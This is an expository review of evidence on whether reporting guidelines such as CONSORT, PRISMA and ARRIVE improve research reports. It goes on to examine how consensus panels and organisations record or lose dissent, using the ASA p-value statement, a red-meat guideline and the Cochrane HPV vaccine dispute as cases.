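Journals seem to require reporting guidelines much less often than they mention them. *A cross-sectional study on the endorsement of reporting guidelines* examined 100 immunology and allergy journals and found that 73 mentioned CONSORT, but only 13 of those required authors to follow it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of surgical journals, which found that 73 mentioned any reporting guideline and ten required authors to use one.

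The lists of endorsers on the guidelines' own websites are unreliable, since they omit some journals that mention the guidelines and include others that don't. PRISMA's site listed 190 journals, fewer than the 250 that mentioned PRISMA in this sample alone. Of the 47 sampled journals on PRISMA's list, 37 did not mention it to authors. BMC published all but one of those 37, so the gap may reflect how BMC organizes its instructions more than the practice of journals in general. CONSORT's list was more accurate, with 73 of 90 listed journals mentioning CONSORT.

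Some reviewers do check papers against reporting guidelines. Wang and colleagues searched published reviewer reports from several journals and found that 45% of the reports in *Trials* mentioned SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols. CONSORT was mentioned in 6% of reports at *PLOS Medicine* and 1% at *BMC Medicine*. Many of the papers were not trials, so the CONSORT percentages understate how often reviewers applied it where it was relevant.

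### The guidelines few journals mention

EQUATOR's library held 282 reporting guidelines in September 2015 and linked to 606 by January 2024. Journals refer to very few of them. *High impact nutrition and dietetics journals' use of publication procedures* found 29 journals that recommended specific guidelines. Together, these journals named 19 guidelines. CONSORT was recommended by 27 journals, while 15 of the others were each recommended by fewer than ten. In the surgical sample, no guideline other than CONSORT and PRISMA was supported by more than 30% of journals.

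These counts measure what journals ask for, which is only a rough guide to what authors use. They also make some guidelines look less successful than they are. Altman and Simera note that most guidelines in the library cover particular clinical areas or aspects of research, while about ten core guidelines cover the main types of study. A checklist for acupuncture trials could serve nearly everyone who runs such trials and never appear in a nutrition journal. To judge it fairly, researchers would have to divide the number of papers that follow it by the number that should. They have done this for few guidelines. *What Affects Authors’ and Editors’ Use of Reporting Guidelines?* reports that few had been evaluated at all when the library held just over 200.

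Explaining why some guidelines succeeded requires studying the neglected ones too. Suppose that ten of the 606 guidelines are widely used and that all ten had journal editors among their authors. If 290 of the others also had editors, only 10 of the 300 guidelines with editors succeeded, or about 3%. If only ten of the others had editors, 10 of 20 succeeded, or 50%. Someone who studied only the ten successes couldn't tell which rate was right.

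Even with a complete count, the effects of these advantages would be hard to separate because they tend to occur together. An editor who helps write a checklist can also publish it, require authors to use it and persuade colleagues at other journals to do the same. CONSORT had all of these advantages within months, so we can't tell from its history what would have happened with the editors' advice but without their power to reject papers.

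Researchers have also studied the successful guidelines most. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* reviewed surveys, interviews and similar studies, and found 18 articles covering 12 guidelines. Ten of the articles dealt with well-known guidelines such as CONSORT and PRISMA, but the search terms included those names, which would have made such articles easier to find.

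## Trials and comparisons of whether checklists improve reports

A journal can endorse CONSORT without changing what it prints, so testing whether a checklist makes reports more complete means reading the reports and counting the checklist items they include. Researchers have compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't, and have run trials that randomised manuscripts or their authors instead of patients.

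### Endorsing journals and the rest

In 2006, Amy Plint and colleagues found eight comparisons, most of them weak, and concluded that CONSORT may improve reporting. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the Cochrane review that updated this work. By then there were 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials.

The reviewers looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding, and a total score. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the 27, but the difference was statistically clear only for the total score and the four outcomes in the table. A ratio of 1 means that reports in endorsing and non-endorsing journals were equally complete.

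| What the report should describe | Evaluations | Trials | Ratio, endorsing to non-endorsing (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers concealed the next allocation | 16 | 2,396 | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
| How they chose the number of patients | 11 | 1,843 | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| How they generated the random sequence | 14 | 2,231 | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| The scientific background and reasons for the trial | 5 | 513 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |

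Even with ratios like these, many reports can still be inadequate. If 30 of every 100 reports in other journals described allocation concealment adequately, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals did so and about 46 did not.

The reviewers used 99% intervals instead of the usual 95% because many of the evaluations were poor or inconsistent with one another. With 27 outcomes, this standard should produce fewer than one false positive on average. Even so, the small difference in the background item was no longer clear when they excluded evaluations that did not quite fit their definition of endorsement. The other three ratios are much larger, and all concern technical details that an author could easily forget. Reports in endorsing journals did not describe the treatments any better.

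Endorsement may not have caused these differences. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, more statisticians and better submissions, any of which could make their reports more complete. Comparing a journal with its own past avoids this problem, but then any general improvement over time looks like an effect of endorsement. *The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* found that reporting of several methods did improve across the trials indexed in PubMed, though it was still well below an acceptable standard. The before-and-after evidence is also limited, since Turner and colleagues had fewer than five evaluations for 15 of the 27 outcomes.

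Other biases could make endorsement look less useful than it is. An author might prepare a paper for a journal that requires CONSORT, have it rejected, and publish the same text in one that doesn't. CONSORT may also have contributed to the general improvement in reporting. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect as well as its cause. Three of the review's five authors led CONSORT and a fourth was on its staff, which they declared.

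The reviewers counted anything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory checklist as endorsement, and they could not find out how many journals checked what authors sent them. The randomised trials mainly help to answer whether such checking matters.

### Giving authors better tools

The largest improvement in any of the trials came from a classroom exercise. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested COBWEB, a website that splits the methods section into text boxes. Each box appears below a list of what CONSORT requires there, with an example. They gave each of 41 master's and doctoral students the protocol of a different real trial and four hours to write six parts of the methods section. Each student had the lists and examples for three randomly chosen parts and wrote the other three without them.

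The parts written with prompts scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, and those written without prompts scored 5.0. Scores for the description of the trial's design rose most, from 2.7 to 8.1. Scores did not clearly improve for blinding or outcomes, where students already scored above 6 without prompts. The average for details that the researchers had marked as essential rose from 6.4 to 7.8, so some of the overall gain came from less important details.

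COBWEB shows that students can follow detailed prompts in a supervised writing session, but not that busy researchers would follow them. The prompts also came from the same CONSORT items that the assessors used for scoring.

In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (2025), Struthers, Harwood and colleagues tried a similar idea with authors writing up their own studies. Half received a Word template with the relevant guideline's items under each heading. The rest received a document recommending the guideline. The researchers had wanted 206 participants but recruited 130, and could analyse only 37 finished manuscripts. Authors with the template reported 57% of the items completely, compared with 50% for the others. Only ten of the 18 authors in the template group said they had used the recommended guideline, although all participants knew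 that experts would check their manuscripts against it.

That trial is too small to show whether templates work. It is even less informative about PRISMA, since only 13 of the 37 manuscripts were systematic reviews. Another team has published a protocol for a trial of templates based on PRISMA.

A larger trial tested help given later, while authors were revising a paper for a journal. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Editors sent authors a link to a website. For half of the manuscripts, the site combined CONSORT with any relevant extensions into a single list, which authors were supposed to complete and submit to the editor. For the rest, it offered only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. Among the 197 manuscripts analysed,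 authors given the combined list reported 51% of the items assessed and the others reported 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial had planned for about 300 manuscripts and a gain of 15 percentage points. It missed the first target because 39% of the 324 manuscripts had to be excluded, mostly because they did not report randomised trials, although editors had been told to send the link only to authors whose manuscripts did. *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (Cobo and González, 2016) suggests further research on how to improve the performance of editorial staff. In more than a fifth of the manuscripts, authors also chose an extension that didn't apply or missed one that did.

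Hopewell and colleagues suggest that the combined list was too long, lacked instructions, and was introduced too late, at the revision stage. COBWEB included instructions and was used from the start of writing, which fits this explanation. But the two trials also differed in who took part and whether anyone supervised them, so those differences could explain COBWEB's better result instead.

### Forms and reminders

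A journal can go further and refuse to process a paper until the authors have filled in the checklist. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this approach, called IICARus, which used ARRIVE, the guideline for animal experiments. The trial randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. For half, the journal told authors that their paper could not go forward without a completed checklist giving the page for each item. If they did not comply, the journal asked again, but then let the paper through anyway. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

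The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors read them without knowing which authors had received the request. None of the papers complied fully with ARRIVE. Full compliance was a very demanding target, so compliance with the checklist's 38 individual parts is more informative. The median paper complied with 39.5% of the relevant parts where the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% where it had not. The only part that clearly improved was the description of the animals' living conditions, which was adequate in 74% of papers in the checklist group and 52% in the other group.

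Authors filled in the form for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, and leaving out the other 31 made little difference to the results. The request also increased the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

The checklist's length may have been part of the problem. Hair and colleagues recommended starting with a smaller number of important items, and the revised guideline, *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, has a core list called the "Essential 10." But a short list didn't help much when journals sent it to peer reviewers. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which journals emailed reviewers the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to check each one. One trial used CONSORT and the other used SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols.

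In the CONSORT trial, which involved seven journals, the 243 published papers contained 69% of the ten items when reviewers got the email and 67% when they didn't. For the 178 published protocols in the other trial, both figures were about 46%. The researchers do not yet know whether the reviewers ignored the email or asked for changes that the authors did not make, though either is plausible. Reviewers are unpaid and busy, and are usually experts in the paper's subject, not in reporting guidelines.

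### Having someone else check

A reviewer whose only job is to check reporting can find many more omissions. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report. After an online training module, each read one manuscript using COBPeer, a tool that breaks eight important areas of CONSORT into yes-or-no questions and asks the reader to compare the trial's main outcome with the one in the public register. The manuscripts had already been through peer review at 24 journals, so the study could compare the juniors with the original reviewers. Two experienced systematic reviewers supplied the reference answers.

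This was a diagnostic accuracy study, not a randomised trial. The juniors caught 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT areas, compared with 20% for the original reviewers. But they also raised more false alarms, correctly passing 61% of the complete areas, compared with 77% for the original reviewers.

With the check on outcomes included, the juniors flagged 593 possible problems, of which 352 (59%) were real according to the reference answers. The original reviewers flagged 211, of which 80 (38%) were real. Since 39% of all the areas had a problem, the original reviewers would have done about as well by flagging areas at random. This is a harsh test, because they had not been asked to do this task and had the rest of the paper to assess. Still, it suggests that editors should not count on ordinary peer review to catch missing items. The study did not test whether authors would have fixed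 the problems.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts that had passed the first editorial screening at *BMJ Open*. For 12 of them, a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years checked eight core CONSORT items and wrote a list of specific requests, such as to state who was blinded instead of just calling the trial "double-blind." The handling editor sent this list to the authors with the ordinary reviews. The other 12 manuscripts had ordinary peer review only.

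Before review, manuscripts in the two groups adequately reported an average of 4.35 and 4.85 of the eight items. Afterwards, the checked group averaged 7.01 and the other group 5.68. After adjustment for the different starting points, checking added 1.43 items. Of the nine checked manuscripts that came back revised, six had all eight items and two others had improved.

The main result depends partly on how the researchers treated six manuscripts that the journal rejected, three in each group. These had no revised version to score, so the researchers gave each one a score of eight minus its original score, because they considered rejecting a badly reported trial a kind of success. A rejected paper with two adequate items therefore counted as having six. Excluding the rejected papers raises the gain to 1.75 items. The gain disappears in the worst case, where the rejected papers in the checked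 group would not have improved and those in the other group would have become perfect. That case is unlikely, given what happened to the papers that were revised, but it shows how much a few manuscripts can affect the result in a trial of 24.

Checking only eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. A journal publishing 100 trials a year would need about 145 hours of a trained person's time, plus more for papers it rejected after review.

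### What the trials support

The next table converts the results to percentage points of the items assessed. The trials used different items and scoring rules, so the figures are only roughly comparable. COBPeer is missing because it did not measure whether papers improved.

| Trial | What the researchers added | Who compared the text with the items | Gain in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
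|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues (COBWEB) | Prompts in a supervised writing session | The writers | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Struthers and colleagues | A template for authors | The authors | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| Hopewell and colleagues (WebCONSORT) | A custom checklist at revision | The authors | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Hair and colleagues (IICARus) | A form requested at submission | The authors | 2.7 (difference between medians) |
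| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | An email to peer reviewers | Reviewers, if they chose to | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | An email to peer reviewers | Reviewers, if they chose to | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests to authors | A trained specialist | 17.9 (3.9 to 32.3) |

Several trials at dozens of journals provide fairly strong evidence that asking either authors or reviewers to use a checklist is not enough. Small gains are still possible, but the WebCONSORT and reminder trials make a gain of much more than ten points unlikely.

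The evidence that checking works is weaker. Only one trial in the table tested it at a journal, with one checker and 24 manuscripts. The low end of its interval is about four points, and the reminders might have achieved as much. Speich and colleagues cite a second trial, from 2011, as also showing a strong improvement from expert review. But Blanco and colleagues, one of whom led that trial, describe its result as "slightly positive" and smaller than its researchers had expected.

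Most studies without randomisation have had similar results. Barnes and colleagues cite one in which reporting in abstracts improved immediately after journals began actively enforcing CONSORT's guideline for abstracts. By contrast, Hair and colleagues cite findings that after ten *Nature* journals began requiring authors to complete a checklist at first revision, reporting in those journals improved relative to similar journals. Other changes at the journals could explain either result, but the *Nature* findings are a reason not to dismiss mandatory forms altogether.

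It is also unclear why checking helped. At *BMJ Open*, authors received a short list of precise requests in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish their paper. They may have complied because the requests were easy to follow, because they could see that someone had read the manuscript closely, or because they wanted the paper accepted. The trial can't separate these reasons. If wanting acceptance mattered most, a specialist's comments would improve AI model reports less, because those reports don't need an editor's approval.

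### Ticked boxes and the text behind them

Critics of checklists often object that authors tick the boxes without changing the paper. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. They randomly sampled 12 trials from three journals that require a checklist and publish it with the paper. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none had used it. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the published text on six core items, and only one paper matched its checklist on all of them.

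In one of the mismatches, the authors had ticked the item on concealing the allocation. Their paper explained that two of the researchers made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly" for each participant. Readers can't tell from this description whether anyone could have known or changed the order in advance, which the item is meant to make clear.

Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Some mismatches were also minor, because information counted as partly inconsistent if it was in a different place from the one given on the checklist. But the 2020 trial by Blanco and colleagues found similar evidence in more manuscripts. All 24 arrived with a completed checklist, but on average their authors had adequately reported fewer than five of the eight core items. In IICARus, the papers with completed checklists, about 300 in all, were hardly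 better than the rest.

Authors who wrongly tick a checklist item may be making an honest mistake. They may believe that a sentence containing the word "randomly" satisfies the item on how they generated the random sequence. The CONSORT item on who was blinded also included the words "if done" at the time, which the 2018 paper suggests could lead authors to think they had nothing to report if their trial was unblinded. A clearer form would help with such mistakes, but would do little about authors who don't read it carefully.

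The objection is therefore right about forms that nobody checks. The stronger claim that checklists make reports worse has less support. Turner and colleagues found no evidence that endorsement does so, and the papers in the IICARus checklist group were no less complete overall than the others. The more likely harm is that an editor sees a completed form and assumes the details are in the paper.

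Two careful readers can disagree about whether a paper reports a checklist item. The IICARus assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the animal species, with a kappa of 0.90. Their agreement on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.03. Struthers and colleagues had two reporting experts assess every manuscript, and the experts needed at least an hour per manuscript on average to settle their disagreements. They often had to go back to the guidelines' explanatory papers, which suggests that the items were ambiguous. An enforced checklist needs items that different checkers would score the same way.

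### Better reports and better research

Reports can improve while the research stays the same. Barnes and colleagues compared their students' work with the published articles on the same trials, which came from two leading medical journals. The parts that students wrote with COBWEB's prompts scored 7.1 for completeness, and the corresponding parts of the articles scored 5.4. The trials were already over, so the prompts could not have changed the treatment or the analysis. The assessors knew which texts were the published ones, and nobody tested whether the students' versions were readable.

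People can mistake better reporting for better trials. Suppose researchers properly conceal the allocation in 40 of every 100 trials, but only 20 of the reports describe how. If a checklist raises that number to 36, descriptions increase by 80% while the number of well-concealed trials stays at 40. Readers can now identify nearly all of the well-concealed trials, but patients in future trials are no better protected unless researchers also start concealing the allocation more often.

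None of the trials in the table measured whether researchers went on to design better studies. Most of the interventions came after the study was finished, and Blanco and colleagues point out that by then faults of reporting can usually be fixed but faults of method often cannot. A trial of whether checklists improve research indirectly would have to give them to researchers who are still planning their studies, then check what the researchers did from records other than their published reports.

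One part of the COBPeer study came closer to this. The reference reviewers compared each manuscript with the trial's public registration and found a changed main outcome in 36 of the 119. Authors can hide a disappointing result this way, and the manuscript can still look complete. The journals' reviewers noticed four of the 36 changes, and the junior researchers, whose tool included an instruction to check the registration, noticed 22.

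## How dissent was recorded, settled or lost

A consensus document, like a trial report, can be incomplete. Readers learn what the panel recommended, but perhaps not how many members objected or why. Organizers sometimes leave this out on purpose, but ordinary steps such as choosing panellists or rewording a sentence can also remove disagreement unintentionally.

### Ways to handle a split

Organizers who can't get everyone to agree have several options, and readers learn something different from each.

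| What organizers do | What readers can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish anonymous ratings | How far apart the panellists were | Who held which view, and why |
| Send panellists' written reasons back to the panel | The arguments, if organizers also publish them | How many people each argument persuaded |
| Print the vote | How many people objected | Their reasons |
| Print a minority statement by those who lost the vote | The dissenters' case in their own words | Milder doubts among the majority |
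| Publish signed commentaries | Who objects to what | How much support each objection has |
| Weaken the wording | That the panel held back from strong advice | Whether the evidence was weak or the panel was divided |
| Drop the item | Nothing, unless organizers list what they dropped | That anyone wanted it |

Most Delphi organizers try to reduce disagreement, but the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method allows a panel to end in disagreement. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains the rules. Panellists rate a medical procedure from 1 to 9, where 1–3 means doctors should not perform it and 7–9 means they should. By one definition, a panel disagrees if at least one rating is 1–3 and at least one is 7–9. A procedure counts as appropriate only if the median is at least 7 and the panel does not disagree.

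Suppose nine panellists rate a procedure 1, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8, and seven of the nine (78%) are in favour, so the procedure would pass a 75% threshold. But under the RAND definition the panel disagreed, and the organizers record the disagreement instead. A more lenient version of the rule, which ignores one extreme rating, would still detect this split but would miss a single dissenter.

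Sending reasons back to the panel works only if panellists give them. *Swedish experts' understanding of active aging from a culturally sensitive perspective* asked panellists to rate 71 statements and explain their ratings, but few explained them. Before the last round, each panellist received the average ratings, the comments and a reminder of their own answers. The organizers particularly encouraged panellists who differed from the average to comment. As in RAND's early exercises, this gave the minority more work than the majority.

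### How disagreement disappears

The choice of panel can remove dissent before anyone votes. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* points out that strict definitions of expertise produce more uniform panels. Varied panels may find it harder to agree, but *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* cites evidence that people accept their conclusions more readily. An organizer who wants a high percentage of agreement therefore has a reason to invite similar people, and the final percentage would not show that this had happened.

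Panellists can also leave between rounds. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would exaggerate the agreement among those who remain. One remedy it mentions is to name in the publication only panellists who completed every round or agreed with the final statement. This gives people a reason to stay, but naming only those who agreed would remove dissenters from the record.

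Drop-out rates are typically large enough to matter. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes trials should measure, gives examples ranging from 0% to 17%. In a study of surgery for oesophageal cancer, 15% of the professionals and 17% of the patients dropped out between the first two rounds.

These figures don't show what the people who left thought. *Beyond the canvas*, a Delphi study on artistic talent, is slightly more informative because it reports the reasons panellists gave for leaving. The panel shrank from 120 people to 111 and then 107. Of the first nine to leave, five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest. None mentioned disagreement, though someone who left because they felt outnumbered might also cite lack of time.

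Even when most panellists stay, the percentage supporting an item can rise simply because opponents leave. *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities*, a Delphi study on elder abuse, treats this risk as fairly low because 81% of panellists stayed between rounds. But suppose 100 people start and 70 support an item. If 19 opponents leave and nobody changes their mind, support rises from 70% to 86% (70 of 81), enough to pass an 80% threshold.

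Organizers can check whether dissenters leave more often by comparing the earlier answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed. This takes little extra work, since they already have the data. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* plans to make this comparison. It will also invite people to the second round even if they missed the first, and check whether the chosen items depend on whose answers are counted. *Prioritizing Electrocardiogram Interpretation for Emergency Medicine Residency Training* compares the two groups by experience instead of opinion, and reports that those who left tended to have fewer years in practice. Only ten people finished in that study, so eight could form an 80% consensus.

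Rewording can hide a dispute even when no one leaves the panel. In an invented example, a panel on AI evaluation considers the item "Evaluators must publish every prompt they used," and half the members object. The organizers change it to "Evaluators should describe their prompts in appropriate detail," which passes unanimously. An evaluator who publishes one vague sentence can claim to comply. The members still disagree about publishing prompts, but the new wording gives them nothing to vote against. If the organizers followed ACCORD, they would list the change and their reasons for it, and readers could see what happened.

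### The statement on p-values

When the American Statistical Association wanted a statement on p-values, it chose people for the panel because they disagreed. Researchers often misinterpret p-values. A p-value is, roughly, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a particular statistical model is true. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to test whether it is fair, the p-value is about 0.057 with 60 heads and about 0.035 with 61. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a single toss could decide whether they report a finding.

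*The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, describes how the American Statistical Association (ASA) wrote the statement. Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, approached more than two dozen experts with different views. Several doubted that the group could agree, but all were willing to take part. Twenty of them met for two days in October 2015 and settled on a set of points. Over the next three months, they reviewed drafts along with the ASA's board and some of the intended readers. The ASA's executive committee approved the final text in January 2016.

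The group handled some disputes by leaving topics out. It omitted alternative hypotheses, types of error and statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) to keep the statement simple, though some members disagreed with that choice. The group also debated at length the issues behind one sentence, which it kept. That sentence says that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis (usually the assumption that there is no effect).

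The ASA published 21 commentaries online with the statement, many by people who had helped to develop it. One was titled "It's not the p-values' fault" and another "P-values are not what they're cracked up to be." A notice named the contributors and said that some opposed all or part of the statement. Readers could therefore find out who objected and why, but not how many contributors opposed any particular sentence, because the ASA did not publish a vote. Anyone who saw the statement quoted elsewhere would probably miss the commentaries.

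Outsiders could object in the same journal. In *Response to the ASA's statement on p-values*, Ionides, Giessing and colleagues (2016) accepted several of the statement's practical points but argued that other parts went against mainstream views.

Contributors could also disagree about the statement's authority. Andrew Gelman, who wrote one of the commentaries, agreed with much of the text but not all of it. In *Thoughts on the American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement* (2021), he thought it fair to say that the 2016 document was not official ASA policy, although Wasserstein and Lazar had called it a policy statement and the executive committee had approved it. A 2019 editorial by Wasserstein, Lazar and a third author made it harder to tell what the ASA's position was. Deborah Mayo, another 2016 commentator, called the two documents "ASA I" and "ASA II" in *The 2019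 ASA Guide to P-values and Statistical Significance* (2019), and a reader could easily take both for the association's view. Gelman thought that a later task force had usefully clarified the official position.

### The red-meat guideline

NutriRECS, an independent group that writes nutrition guidelines, published a vote in *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper suggested that adults continue to eat as much unprocessed red meat and processed meat as they already did, while most existing guidelines advised people to eat less. It labelled both recommendations weak and the evidence low-certainty.

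The panel had 14 members, including three from outside health care, and relied on five systematic reviews. Eleven members voted for the recommendations, and three voted instead for a weak recommendation to eat less meat, so they disagreed about the direction of the advice. The 79% majority would have fallen just short of an 80% threshold. The guideline's methods section describes how members considered the evidence but gives no threshold for the vote.

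Members could reach opposite conclusions from the same estimates. In observational studies, eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week was associated with seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime. Johnston and colleagues doubted that meat was the cause, and thought most people who enjoyed it would not give it up for such a small and uncertain benefit. They had chosen to advise individuals, but a government might consider the total, which would be 700,000 fewer cancer deaths if the estimate were right and 100 million adults cut back.

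The guideline gives the 11–3 vote beside each recommendation and lists the lack of unanimity among its limitations. But the abstract says only that "the panel suggests" continuing, which many readers would take to mean the whole panel. The text does not give the three dissenters' reasons. Even a one-paragraph minority statement could have explained whether they trusted the evidence more than their colleagues did or valued a small benefit more.

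The guideline's opponents started campaigning before it came out. Rubin (2020), in *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties*, reported that the journal's editor, Christine Laine, received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most with the same wording. Four days before publication, David Katz and 11 other members of the True Health Initiative, which promotes healthy lifestyles, asked her to retract the papers pre-emptively while the journal reviewed them further. Another group petitioned the US Federal Trade Commission and later asked Philadelphia's district attorney to investigate possible "reckless endangerment." Critics also accused some of the guideline's authors of hiding financial ties, and Rubin found many such ties among the critics.

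The opponents also had scientific objections. Harvard Nutrition Source's *New “guidelines” say continue red meat consumption habits, but recommendations contradict evidence* said that the advice contradicted a large body of research linking red meat to diabetes, heart disease, some cancers and early death. Katz told Rubin that GRADE was the wrong tool for nutrition, because researchers can't randomly assign people to diets for decades. A different vote by a panel using GRADE would not satisfy a critic who rejects its low starting rating for observational studies.

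Katz did not write a letter to the journal or comment on its website, where readers of the guideline would have been more likely to find his objections. He told Rubin that he could respond faster and reach more people through his own blogs. True Health Initiative's *Response to Assertions Concerning our Response to Red Meat Reports* denied any intention to repress science. Still, asking an editor to withhold a paper differs from asking her to print a reply, because withholding the paper keeps readers from comparing the two arguments.

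John Sievenpiper, who signed the retraction request, had helped write one of the systematic reviews behind the guideline. Laine reminded him that he had confirmed his agreement with that paper's conclusions. He said he still agreed with them but not with the guideline, which he had not helped write. His position was consistent, since the same evidence can support different recommendations. But the review team was separate from the panel, as is usual for guidelines, so he had no vote on the recommendation. Organizers could let reviewers publish a signed comment without giving them any power over the panel's decision.

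### The Cochrane dispute

In May 2018, Cochrane published a systematic review of vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. It covered 26 trials with 73,428 women. Two months later, in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2018) argued in *The Cochrane HPV vaccine review was incomplete and ignored important evidence* that the review had missed nearly half of the eligible trials and had assessed harms poorly. They also objected to its use of "placebo" for injections that contained an aluminium compound or another vaccine. Two of the three critics were from Cochrane's own Nordic centre, including Peter Gøtzsche, who was the centre's director and a member of Cochrane's governing board.

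Cochrane's top two editors, Tovey and Soares-Weiser, investigated and replied in *Cochrane's Editor in Chief responds to BMJ EBM article criticizing HPV review*. They conceded that the review had missed a few studies, but said that adding them made little or no difference to the main result. They thought the critics had substantially overstated their case. The critics stood by their analysis in *Response to Cochrane editors* (2018).

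Heneghan and Onakpoya (2018), editors of the journal that had published the critique, then reviewed the dispute point by point in *Editors' Review of BMJ EBM's Analysis of Cochrane's HPV Systematic Review*. They found errors in the critique but considered its title and conclusions justified. They sent their assessment to everyone involved and invited public comment before issuing any formal correction. They were not fully independent, as both declared that they had often published with one of the critics.

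The next table shows how much the counts differed. Each percentage is the number of missing women divided by the sum of that number and the original 73,428.

| Who counted | Eligible trials missed | Women missed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critics, July 2018 | 20 | "Half of the participants" | About 50%, as claimed |
| Cochrane's editors, September 2018 | 5 | 5,267 | 7% |
| The journal's editors, October 2018 | 16 | 25,550, from the critics' corrected figures | 26% |

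The critics had mistakenly counted male participants in three studies. Heneghan and Onakpoya proposed new wording with the corrected number but kept the phrase "possibly half of the participants," which does not match that number.

Another disagreement was about what to count. For one large trial, the critics found 2,028 serious adverse events where the Cochrane review had 1,664. The critics had added up the entries for each type of event, so they counted a woman who had two types twice, while the review counted her once. Publishing both calculations let readers see that neither side had invented its figure.

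The exchange also led to changes in the analysis. According to the critics' reply, Cochrane's editors had added data to 20 of the review's 66 meta-analyses and produced seven new ones. But in mid-September the review did not yet include these changes, so someone who read only the review would not have known about them.

By then, Cochrane was also in a dispute over Gøtzsche's membership. On 13 September, its governing board voted to expel him by six votes to five, with one abstention. Four of the five opponents resigned the next day. In their resignation letter, Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) called the expulsion disproportionate. They explained that board members had to defend every decision in public, which they could not do in good conscience.

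Cochrane (2018) confirmed in written answers to its members that trustees who lose a vote must comply with the result or resign. It said that the board had acted because of Gøtzsche's behaviour over many years, such as using Cochrane letterhead for opinions that Cochrane did not share, and not because of his scientific views. The board had found by 11 votes to none, with one abstention, that he had broken its code of conduct, so the dissenters seem to have objected mainly to the punishment. In the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), Gøtzsche blamed a loss of "scientific pluralism." Outsiders could not fully judge these accounts because the board kept much of the evidence confidential.

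The resignations changed the next vote. Verbeek (2018) explains in *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* that two more members had to leave to keep the required balance between elected and appointed trustees. Hawkes (2018) reports in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal* that only people who had voted for the expulsion were left to hear Gøtzsche's appeal. On 25 September, Cochrane's board voted unanimously to end his membership. Only half of the voting members had supported expulsion 12 days earlier, but no one had to change their mind for the vote to become unanimous. Drop-out from a Delphi panel can raise agreement in the same way, but here the earlier vote was public.

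### One voice or several

People who want a statement to present a single view argue that readers need to know what to do. A doctor has to either prescribe a drug or not, and a list of objections may not help with that choice. Critics can also use any sign of disagreement to discredit sound advice. One Cochrane member worried that opponents of vaccination were already exploiting the Gøtzsche affair. In the dispute over meat, the director of the True Health Initiative complained of a "misconception" that doctors can't agree on what people should eat.

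Those who want disagreement to be visible argue that it makes a document more credible and easier to correct. Gartlehner and colleagues wrote that the public and researchers valued the plurality of views within Cochrane. The HPV dispute supports the second claim, because outside criticism led Cochrane's editors to look for missing data. The dispute also exposed errors by the critics, who later published their own review of the vaccines. Bastian (2020) argued in *What the systematic review of HPV vaccine clinical study reports does* that this review showed the risks of relying too heavily on the long trial reports that companies prepare. But publishing criticism doesn't guarantee agreement. As late as December 2025, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) were disputing Cochrane's newer reviews in *The Cochrane reviews on HPV vaccines*.

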